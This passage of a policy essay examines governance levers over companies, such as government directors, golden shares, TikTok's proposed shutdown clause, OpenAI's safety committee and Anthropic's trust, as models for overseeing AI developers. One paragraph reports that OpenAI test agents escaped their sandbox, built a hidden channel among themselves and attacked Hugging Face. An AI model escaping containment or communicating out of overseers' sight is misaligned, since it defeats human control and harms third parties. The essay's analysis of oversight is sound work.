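These directors took instructions fairly openly. The Chancellor told MPs that one represented the Admiralty and the other the Treasury, and that they consulted those departments when they needed guidance on policy (Hansard, 1922). Parliament learned much less than the departments did. When an MP asked for a statement on the company's progress, the reply referred him to its annual reports and the chairman's speeches to shareholders (Hansard, 1918).

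Neither director is known to have used the veto. In 1929 some people wanted the government to use its position to force down the price of petrol. The Prime Minister declined, citing the Bradbury letter. In any case, the veto could not have made the board lower prices.

The lack of vetoes may mean that the system worked well. A director who hears about a plan in committee can object before anyone proposes a resolution, and colleagues who know about the veto have good reason to listen. But a 1951 letter casts doubt on whether the government always heard about plans early enough. Iran's parliament had just voted to nationalise the oil industry, which threatened the company's main business. On 12 April Sir Edward Bridges of the Treasury wrote to the company that it was "more than ever necessary" to keep the government in touch with its general policy. He asked for consultation "in good time"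 on anything that might seriously affect its position in Iran.

Bridges praised the existing cooperation, so the letter may have been partly a formality. Still, the government felt the need to ask in writing for advance notice, even though it owned a majority of the shares and had two directors with a veto.

The letter became public in 1977, when Oonagh McDonald, a Labour MP, asked how the government's directors at BP could exercise their veto. The minister replied that the directors had the same access to relevant information as any other director and that the company's articles set out the veto's terms, but he gave no example of its use (Hansard, 1977).

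A director with this kind of veto would solve one problem at U.S. Steel, which apparently decided for itself that its plan for Granite City did not need consent. The government's directors at Anglo-Persian could block any resolution, so managers did not have to decide whether one fell within a list of matters requiring consent. But the veto works only on decisions that reach a meeting, so it would not stop an AI developer's managers from releasing a model if they can do so on their own authority.

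### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders, which gives the lenders money to lend again. Fannie Mae began as a government agency and became a private company with a congressional charter in 1968. Each company's charter called for a board of 18 directors, five of them appointed by the President, according to the property news service Inman (2007).

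Both companies had accounting scandals. In 2003 Freddie Mac admitted that it had understated its past profits by about $5 billion, which made its earnings look steadier than they were. The next year the companies' regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, found that Fannie Mae had also broken accounting rules. Fannie Mae eventually cut $6.3 billion from its reported profits.

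No presidential appointee is known to have warned the government in either case. The appointees made up more than a quarter of each board, so they could have asked questions together, but managers prepared the figures that all 18 directors saw. At Fannie Mae, the regulator's examiners found the problem by inspecting the accounts directly. In April 2005 the regulator tightened its rules on how both boards worked and how the companies paid directors and managers, partly because of what its special examinations had found (OFHEO 2005).

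By May 2007 all ten presidential seats were empty. The House of Representatives had just passed a bill to abolish them and reduce each board to 13 members. The Bush administration supported the change, which is probably why it had left the seats vacant. A reasonable argument for abolishing them was that presidential appointees could encourage investors to think the government stood behind the companies' debts, while doing little to control the risks. Congress abolished the seats in 2008.

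The government took over both companies a few weeks later, on 6 September 2008, as the housing market collapsed. Their new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, became conservator, which means it runs them in place of their shareholders and directors. Fannie Mae's *Board of Directors* explains that the agency took over all the board's powers, then appointed a new board and gave it some of those powers.

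The government had far more influence over the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2025 than in 2000, when the President had five votes out of 18. In March 2025, three days after taking office, the new director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, Bill Pulte, removed eight of Fannie Mae's directors and six of Freddie Mac's, according to The Real Deal's *Trump-appointed FHFA director overhauls Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac boards* (2025). He appointed four new members to each board, including himself, and became chairman of both. Pulte had the power to do this because a statute had put his agency in charge of the companies.

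### Loyalty and confidentiality

Suppose a government director at an AI developer learns on Monday that the company will publish a model's weights on Friday. She has seen the test results and thinks the model could help someone make a biological weapon. She argues against the release at the board meeting and loses. Can she call the minister?

Jackson would have said she must. In his dispute with the Senate, he argued that the Bank's government directors were public officers whom the President could dismiss at any time, and that their job was to watch the company for the public. He pointed out that the government would keep its five seats even if it sold all its shares, so the directors could not be there simply to represent a shareholder.

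Under ordinary company law, a government-appointed director may not be free to warn the minister, because her fiduciary duty normally includes keeping the company's secrets. She can oppose the release for the company's sake, since a catastrophe involving its model might ruin it. But if the other directors have considered that risk and accepted it, her call to the minister could look like a breach of duty, especially if it leads to a court order that costs the company a lot of money.

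Delaware courts generally allow a director who represents a particular stockholder to share board information with that stockholder. However, once the government and the board are openly at odds, the board can form a committee without the government's director and discuss the release there. Biddle's exchange committee excluded the government's directors in much the same way in 1833, without a prior court dispute.

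Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality. The Bank's defenders objected that publishing its dealings would expose its customers' private accounts. Taney correctly answered that proving a bank was buying political influence required looking at its loans to individuals. But a government that sees those loans can also use the information. In January 1835 the Senate asked Jackson whether a government director had sent him a report on the Bank's loans to George Poindexter, a senator who had become one of his opponents. Jackson began his reply, the *Special Message*, by recalling his objections to the Senate's earlier requests. The senators' suspicion was understandable, since Jackson had told them the year before that he expected regular and full reports from these directors.

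An AI developer's board papers could contain trade secrets, details of unfixed security flaws and customer information, and the government might be a customer or own part of a competitor. The developer would therefore resist letting a government director report whatever she liked. It might accept a narrower right, such as sending planned release dates and the results of listed safety tests to one named office. If the charter contained that right, she could share those documents without having to choose between the company's rules and the public's safety. The agreements that govern security directors in foreign-owned companies include similar written reporting duties.

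The office that received the director's report would also need some power of its own. Gilpin and his colleagues could not win a vote at the Bank, but they reported to a President whose Treasury Secretary could move the government's money. If the minister has no comparable power, or cannot get a court order until the following Monday, even a timely warning from the director will not stop Friday's release.

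## Security directors and the shutdown clause TikTok offered

Some American defence contractors have foreign owners, and the government requires their boards to include directors who protect classified work from those owners. Unlike the government's directors at the Second Bank, these directors can report problems to an agency that can revoke the company's clearance. In 2022 TikTok, which ByteDance owns, offered the US government a much more elaborate version of this arrangement, including a right to suspend the American service. The government turned the offer down, partly because it doubted it would know when to use that right.

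### How the Pentagon supervises foreign-owned contractors

A contractor needs a security clearance for its facility before it can handle classified information. If it has a foreign owner, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, may first require limits on the owner's influence. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* compares three ways of doing this:

- Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner hands its ownership rights to American proxy holders, and the company has to be able to operate independently of the owner.
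- A voting trust works in the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title in the company to trustees whom DCSA approves.
- Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps its rights, but American outside directors monitor its decisions.

A proxy board has three proxy holders, and a board under a special security agreement has three outside directors, according to the recruitment firm ZRG Partners in *Navigating Board Requirements of the US National Industrial Security Program*. Proxy agreements can be strict. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018) quotes one requirement to "effectively exclude the Shareholder" from influence over the company's business or management.

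A special security agreement lets the foreign owner appoint an inside director, who can speak and vote on ordinary business but may not have unauthorised access to classified information. According to *Field Operations*, an archived Defense Department page, the outside directors and company managers with security clearances form a Government Security Committee to oversee classified work and exports. U.S. Steel has a committee of the same name. The outside directors must have no previous ties to the company or its owner. Besides their usual fiduciary duties, they have a regulatory duty to shield the company from foreign influence, according to the consultancy ISI Defense.

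Security directors are hard to ignore. The lawyers Brower and Capito (2025) warn in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that companies may struggle to remove a troublesome outside director, who can complain to the government that the owner is exercising improper control.

DCSA also inspects contractors, though not as often as its guidance suggests. *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, counts more than 12,500 cleared facilities, including American-owned ones. In fiscal 2025, DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security, 329 of them in the field. They did over 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 violations. Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, but at the 2025 pace the average facility would wait more than two and a half years. DCSA sets the schedule itself,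 so it can visit riskier facilities more often.

GAO's 2005 audit of contractors under foreign influence, *Industrial Security*, found that the government depended on these contractors to report their own foreign business deals and could not be sure its oversight was sufficient. GAO recommended that the Defense Department collect and analyse the results of its annual meetings with the contractors, along with their compliance reports, but the department declined, according to GAO's page on the recommendations. DCSA has since replaced the audited agency, but the findings show that a government can have approved directors, annual meetings and regular inspections without knowing how well they work together.

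### TikTok's draft agreement

ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and moved most of its users to TikTok the next year. CFIUS investigated the purchase, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance challenged the order in court, but the two sides paused the case to negotiate. TikTok submitted its final draft of a national security agreement on 23 August 2022.

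The US government worried mainly that China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans or covertly change which videos they saw. Chinese law requires companies to help the security services and to keep that help secret. ByteDance already had a state-appointed director at one of its Chinese subsidiaries, and the US government said the company also had a Communist Party committee of at least 138 employees.

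The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), a collection of documents from the later litigation, contains sworn statements about the draft. David Newman, the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, explained why the government had rejected it. Christopher Simkins, an expert for TikTok who once represented the Justice Department on CFIUS, defended the draft.

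Under the draft, a new subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security would run the American service. It would have three security directors, all approved by the government and with no ties to ByteDance. Simkins said these directors would owe their fiduciary duty to the US government. They would therefore be much freer to call a minister than an ordinary government appointee would be. The parties never signed the agreement, so no court had to decide how such a duty would fit with the law of Delaware, where the subsidiary was incorporated.

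The software company Oracle would store American users' data, inspect TikTok's source code and run the service on its own servers. ByteDance would still write the code, but its updates would not reach American users until Oracle had reviewed them. A separate source-code inspector would check Oracle's work, and a monitor and two auditors would check compliance with the rest of the agreement. TikTok would pay for all of this. The agreement required anyone who discovered a violation to report it to the government within a day.

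### Two billion lines of code

TikTok told the government in 2022 that its source code had 2 billion lines. Newman compared this with about 50 million lines for the Windows operating system and 10 million for the video-calling program Zoom. He said Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review the code, even if ByteDance stopped changing it, and ByteDance updated it regularly.

The draft nevertheless required Oracle to finish its first review in 180 days, or about 11 million lines a day, which was too many for its staff to read in full. Simkins said reviewers normally use automated scans, compare borrowed open-source code with the public originals, and read only selected parts themselves. After the first review, Oracle would need to examine only the changes. It would also run the finished program in a secure environment to see how it behaved.

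He also objected to Newman's comparison. The 2 billion lines of code covered everything on TikTok's servers as well as the app, while the iPhone app alone had 18.6 million. Google reportedly had about 2 billion lines nearly a decade earlier.

Simkins was probably right that a useful review was possible despite the size of the code. In this kind of review, reviewers can find a good deal of malicious code without reading every line. But Newman claimed that a perfect review was impossible, and Simkins's methods don't refute that. The value of an imperfect review depends on how hard ByteDance would try to hide something from the reviewers.

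The program that runs a large AI model is short compared with TikTok's, but most of the model's behaviour comes from its parameters, which reviewers cannot read as they would read code. They have to test the model instead and hope that it behaves the same way after release.

### What the code would not show

Newman's stronger argument was that Oracle could check every line of code and still miss the danger. TikTok employees could promote a video by hand, a practice called heating, and viewers could not tell. TikTok used heating for ordinary commercial reasons, but China could use it to spread videos it liked.

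Manipulation would also be hard to detect from the videos users see. Suppose a foreign adversary invades an American ally, and TikTok users start seeing many videos critical of the alliance. They might be seeing them because the videos are popular, because TikTok's staff consider them newsworthy, or because China asked TikTok to show them. Newman said the government would have little ability to tell which.

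Simkins answered that the draft treated heating as something outsiders could audit. Each promotion campaign would have an identification number and would need the American subsidiary's approval before it reached American users. Oracle and the outside monitor would then compare the campaigns with TikTok's written policies. An advisory council of outside experts would review the rules for human moderators.

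These controls would make crude manipulation risky, but they would work less well against someone who chose videos that complied with the written policies and also served China's interests. Simkins said the code review was meant to stop anyone from secretly tampering with the algorithm, not necessarily to examine how it made recommendations.

Newman also said that monitors would see data leaving for ByteDance but could not tell a legitimate transfer from a harmful one. Simkins disagreed, saying the draft allowed only narrow categories of data to leave, with usernames and phone numbers scrambled, and required Oracle to block any unauthorised transfer.

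An AI developer's regulator could easily face Newman's problem. If a model that writes software occasionally leaves a security hole, the cause might be a mistake or deliberate sabotage, and the faulty code could look the same either way.

### Who would have watched TikTok

Newman said checking compliance would take far more resources than the government and Oracle had. Kevin Vorndran, who ran the FBI's counterintelligence division, said the bureau had no agents or analysts devoted to monitoring such agreements. It got involved when one of the agencies responsible for an agreement asked for help.

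Simkins replied that Oracle, the inspector, the monitor and the auditors would do most of the work and send their findings to the government. This is a good answer to the concern about staffing, but it is less convincing on the government's lack of knowledge, because these outsiders would have no more insight than the government into what Chinese officials said to ByteDance.

The government could accept weaker monitoring if it trusted the company, but it did not trust ByteDance. Newman cited press reports that four ByteDance auditors had lost their jobs in 2022 for improperly tracking journalists through their IP addresses. He contrasted ByteDance with foreign-owned defence contractors, which have a strong financial reason to comply because they could lose their classified contracts. Simkins objected that the government had made such agreements in scores of cases where it had negative intelligence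 about the foreign parent company.

Newman also described the kind of agreement that works well. If a Chinese company invests in a business near a military base, CFIUS can require a fence, a guard and a log of everyone who enters, and an inspector can check the log against camera footage. Neither he nor Simkins could name an equivalent record of a recommendation algorithm's influence.

Parts of Newman's statement about monitoring remain classified. Simkins had not seen them either, so outsiders cannot fully judge this part of the dispute.

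### The shutdown clause

TikTok called the government's right to suspend the service a "kill switch", although the draft called it a temporary stop. It worked in stages:

1. The government would decide that TikTok had committed one of a list of violations, such as running code that Oracle had not reviewed or breaking the rules on access to protected data.
2. It would order a stop, which had to take effect within three days.
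3. If TikTok did not comply, the government could direct Oracle to cut off American users.

Oracle had a separate power to suspend access if it found problems in the source code, and could keep the service offline until ByteDance fixed them.

Simkins said he knew of no other CFIUS agreement with a unilateral remedy this strong. The remedy would also have been unusually easy to enforce, because the service would have run on Oracle's servers and an American company could have switched it off without ByteDance's cooperation.

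Newman thought the clause was nearly useless against the dangers that worried him. The government would have "to know, in sufficient time to act, of an imminent threat", which he considered unlikely. The clause also required one of the listed violations, so the government could not stop the service based only on its own intelligence about a risk. ByteDance could contest each step, in court or informally.

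Better drafting could have fixed the second and third problems. The agreement could have let the government shut TikTok down on reasonable suspicion and required the app to stay offline during any lawsuit. But neither change would have helped if the government didn't suspect that China was manipulating the videos.

A shutdown right is still worth having if the holder can recognise some of the violations or damage. Oracle would probably notice if TikTok tried to run unreviewed code, because Oracle controlled the servers. If criminals started using a hosted AI model to attack hospitals, officials could order the developer to suspend it without understanding why its safeguards had failed. The order would come too late for the first victims but could protect others. It would do almost nothing if the model were open-weight.

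A shutdown right does very little against harm that stays hidden. A rule that keeps software offline until a reviewer approves it, as TikTok's draft did for updates, works better. If the reviewer is unsure, the software stays off, whereas under a shutdown clause it stays on. But reviewers who are often unsure would delay many harmless products and face heavy pressure to approve them. They could also approve a dangerous product because their tests missed the problem.

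### What the courts decided

The government told TikTok in March 2023 that the draft was insufficient and that ByteDance would have to sell the American business. Congress wrote that requirement into law in April 2024. A House committee report in the first volume of the *Joint Appendix* says the law treats an app as foreign-controlled if owners from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea hold at least 20% or direct it in some other way. Companies that kept distributing or hosting such an app could owe up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for TikTok's about 170 million American users.

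TikTok argued that the draft agreement would have protected national security with less harm to free speech. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* on 6 December 2024. It accepted that the agreement would have reduced the risk somewhat. But it treated the disputes over Oracle's review and the shutdown clause as questions of national security judgment, and said it could "neither fault nor second guess" the government's doubts about monitoring and trust.

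The court deferred to officials who thought the agreement would fail, without itself establishing that it would. The government conceded that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025.

The appeals court also had doubts about the shutdown clause because, it said, involving the government in the daily operation of a major communications platform would raise free-speech questions that a sale would not. A government with the right to suspend a chatbot could face a similar objection, especially if it could act on suspicion alone.

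The government could reject TikTok's shutdown clause because it preferred a sale, and it is much easier to check who owns a company than what its algorithm is doing. A sale could remove the danger because the danger came from ByteDance and the Chinese government's power over it. But an AI model that helps people build biological weapons would be just as dangerous under a new owner, so a government that turned down a weak shutdown right over an AI developer might have no better alternative.

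### What the government holds now

Trump, who returned to office three days after the Supreme Court's ruling, repeatedly delayed enforcement while the companies arranged a deal. In September 2025, three months after he obtained the U.S. Steel share, a White House official said the government would have no equity stake in TikTok's American business and "no golden share" (Clifford, 2025, *US Won’t Get Stake or ‘Golden Share’ in TikTok Deal*). Bloomberg Law's *No Golden Share For US in TikTok Deal, White House Says* (2025) adds that the government would not select a director either. Built In mentions reports that the government would choose one of the seven directors, but the White House was in a better position to know.

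Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each agreed to take 15% of a new joint venture, according to a company memo reported by Fortune (2025). Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold 30.1%. ByteDance would keep 19.9%, just under the law's 20% threshold, and would still be the largest single shareholder. It would also keep the intellectual property in TikTok's algorithm, according to *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV* (Lv, 2025).

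The government appears to have fewer rights inside the American business than TikTok offered it in 2022. It has no known power to approve directors or suspend the service. It still has the 2024 law, which would presumably apply again if ByteDance regained control. The law also requires a sale to end any cooperation with ByteDance over the operation of the algorithm, but the President decides whether a particular deal does this.

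The joint venture relies on some of the safeguards that Newman had considered inadequate. It grew out of TikTok U.S. Data Security, and it continuously reviews the source code with Oracle's help, according to Silver Lake. The main difference is that ByteDance now owns less than a fifth of the American business, whereas under the draft it would have kept all of it, so the venture's managers should find it easier to resist pressure from ByteDance. But Oracle now owns part of the business whose code it checks, and would lose money if its findings led to the service being taken offline.

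## Release vetoes inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has given a committee of its own nonprofit the power to halt the release of a model, whereas TikTok offered a shutdown right to a government. The committee has formally delayed releases twice, and its power is closer to a veto over AI deployments than any golden share discussed so far. Anthropic also has special shares, but they let their holders vote for directors, not veto models.

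OpenAI set up its committee after several episodes in which the people overseeing the company heard about a release late or not at all.

### ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit business, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The directors needed no special veto because they could tell management not to release something, provided they knew about it beforehand.

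When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its board apparently found out from Twitter, as DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) recounts. Helen Toner, a director at the time, made this public in 2024. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after she left, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a reasonable defence of the launch, but a weaker one of not telling the board. Managers had decided that the release wasn't important enough to bring to the board, and it turned out to be the most important in the company's history.

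OpenAI also shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor, to review major models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of it. Microsoft said the board had approved the test afterwards.

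Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified about the joint board in 2026 in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the model was not a huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" for more powerful ones, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The Indian test also exposed a weakness in any shared veto. Microsoft had the model and could run it without OpenAI's help, so the veto worked only if Microsoft's own staff followed the procedure.

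The facts of a third episode are still in dispute. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. The former director Tasha McCauley also said in a deposition that Altman had been dishonest about that launch. An expert witness for Musk, David Schizer, said a board could not accept such conduct, but Piedmont Exedra notes that he was assuming Molo's account was true. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict doesn't settle the dispute over the safety review, because the lawsuit was mainly about whether Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a moneymaking business.

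### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They had a clear legal right to do it, but he was back in the job within five days.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Some employees stood to make a lot of money from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt, but money was not the only motive. Campbell, who cared enough about safety procedures to testify about them, said she had thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Toner and McCauley left the board as part of the settlement.

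AI Productivity, a technology site, concludes that a board that can't remove its chief executive isn't really governing. That goes a little far, because OpenAI's directors handled Altman's dismissal badly. They gave staff and investors no example of what he had done, so it was easy to believe they had no good reason. A committee that halted a release could at least point to a test result.

OpenAI's defence is that the dismissal was not about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and reported in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, which would mean that the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model when they dismissed him in November 2023.

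The episode still matters for a release veto because a board threatens dismissal when a chief executive ignores its instructions. A halt is a much smaller demand, since employees keep their jobs and shares, and many of those working on safety might welcome it. But if Altman refused to comply, the directors would have to consider dismissing him again, and everyone at OpenAI remembers that the first dismissal was reversed. A government with a golden share would be in a stronger position because it could go to court without needing the company's staff to stay.

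### What the Foundation's shares cover

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in October 2025 OpenAI settled on a structure that kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose.

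Delaware had an unusual interest in the deal because its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as the beneficiary. Her independent financial adviser was Moelis & Company, the bank whose founder's consent rights had been disputed in the Delaware courts.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI, sets out the rights that go with them. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs its written approval to:

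- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares, or (with some exceptions) create other shares that vote on directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N shares for harm

These rights are much like those in a British golden share of the 1980s. They protect control of the company but do not cover its products.

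The release veto comes from a separate contract between the Foundation and the company. The contract gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know how it defines safety and security or what happens if the company goes ahead without approval. If the only remedy is a lawsuit, the Foundation would need an injunction before the release to stop it.

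The Foundation's second remedy is to replace the company's directors. But almost the same people sit on both boards, so most of the Foundation's directors would be dismissing themselves. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley points out that this overlap badly undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors.

A clause in OpenAI's charter makes this overlap less worrying than it would be elsewhere. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders or anything else. This means they are not supposed to weigh the profit from a release against its risks, as directors of an ordinary company can.

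The attorneys general themselves did not get a veto over models. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, and must warn it of any material change in the committee's authority. Senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI does not have to tell either state about a release in advance. If the company ignored the committee, the states could probably sue it for breaking its commitments, but perhaps only after the release.

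Critics disagreed about how much the states had won. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against the change, says the result is contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

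### The committee

When the board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations and Altman was one of its members, according to OpenAI (2024). That September the board gave it real authority, and Altman stepped down from it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, according to The Decoder. D'Angelo was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman.

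The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the committee can demand safety measures and halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee can therefore act on dangers that nobody listed in advance, a power that a European government would find hard to write into a lawful golden share.

Its members also get better information than the board had in 2022. Senior managers brief them on the safety evaluations for major releases. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive. These arrangements should prevent another surprise like the ChatGPT release, provided managers tell the directors about a release. They don't help if managers have missed a danger,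 because the committee mostly sees tests that the company chose and ran.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since evaluated advanced models for the US government. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to give the Foundation the second independent director that the states had required within a year. He remains a government adviser, but the OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He therefore does not give the government a way to learn about OpenAI's models.

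Christiano also seems unlikely to simply approve whatever OpenAI proposes. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

### Two formal delays

For a long time nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever used its power. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter declined to say whether it had, because the proceedings were confidential.

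Kolter testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, he added that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by requesting more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

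This record is better than that of most golden shares because it is sworn testimony from the person in charge and describes both formal requests and informal pressure. The informal delays may be more encouraging. They suggest that the company normally waits for the committee to finish its review before releasing a model, so unsure members can delay a release just by asking questions.

But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed as a result. One delay might have kept a dangerous model from the public, or both might have been brief and procedural. Management never resisted, so the two delays don't show whether the committee could stop a release that OpenAI's managers were determined to make, and it is not known to have done so.

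The committee may have played no part in the best-documented delay of 2026. In August OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model after tests could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It released the model two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

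OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the delay to the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy for dangerous capabilities, and does not mention the committee. It also gives evidence that the extra weeks were useful. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

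*Not For Private Gain* objects that the framework contained no safeguards for a model this capable, so OpenAI had to devise them when the model already existed. Even so, a company that stops itself depends less on a veto. The harder case is when managers think a model is safe and the committee doesn't.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The worst known incident at OpenAI occurred during internal testing, not through a release. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

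Not For Private Gain bases its account of the events on OpenAI's technical report and press coverage. About 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they had improvised. Staff had noticed agents communicating as early as May but did not grasp what it meant. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and restarted its cyber evaluations three days later. Around 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

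A veto over releases could not have prevented this. But the committee's authority also covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it could presumably have ordered the tests to stop. To do that, its members would have needed to hear about the warning signs in June, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone told them. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, according to Fortune (2026).

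Part of the problem may be a lack of staff. The committee's members have other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI can reasonably answer that the company has the expertise, with about 200 people working on safety by Kolter's account, and that it has to give the Foundation the help it reasonably needs. But those 200 people report to the managers whose decisions the committee reviews.

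Some of them may also have become less willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three wrote to the committee that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* denies that they were the source of a leak to the press and argues that they had followed the working norms of the time. This is only their side of an employment dispute. If they are right about the fear, though, the committee has lost some of the people most likely to tell it what management left out of a briefing.

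OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will work on site to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This is a serious response to the complaint that the company assesses its own safety. It would help the committee most if the assessors could report alarming results directly to Kolter.

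### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Before he worked for the government, Christiano was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a role that gave him no power to halt a release.

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it announced that it had amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the Trust can hold. The shares let the Trust elect and remove one of Anthropic's directors at first, rising in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The Trust picked the software executive Jay Kreps as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

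The Class T shares also entitle the Trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but this doesn't give it the right to block them. As Anthropic describes it, the Trust also has no vote on individual models. It therefore can't stop a release directly and can only choose directors who might.

Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that Anthropic will launch a dangerous model on Friday. They can try to persuade the directors and, if that fails, remove the ones they elected and appoint replacements. The replacements would have to call a meeting, win a majority and order management to stop the launch, all before Friday. They would also owe their duties to Anthropic rather than to the Trust. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests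 of people the company affects. That allows them to put safety first but, unlike the clause in OpenAI's charter, doesn't require them to ignore stockholders' financial interests.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement, which most amendments require. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains more seats. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless, partly because Anthropic had not published the thresholds. Without them, outsiders could not tell how few investors could overrule the trustees.

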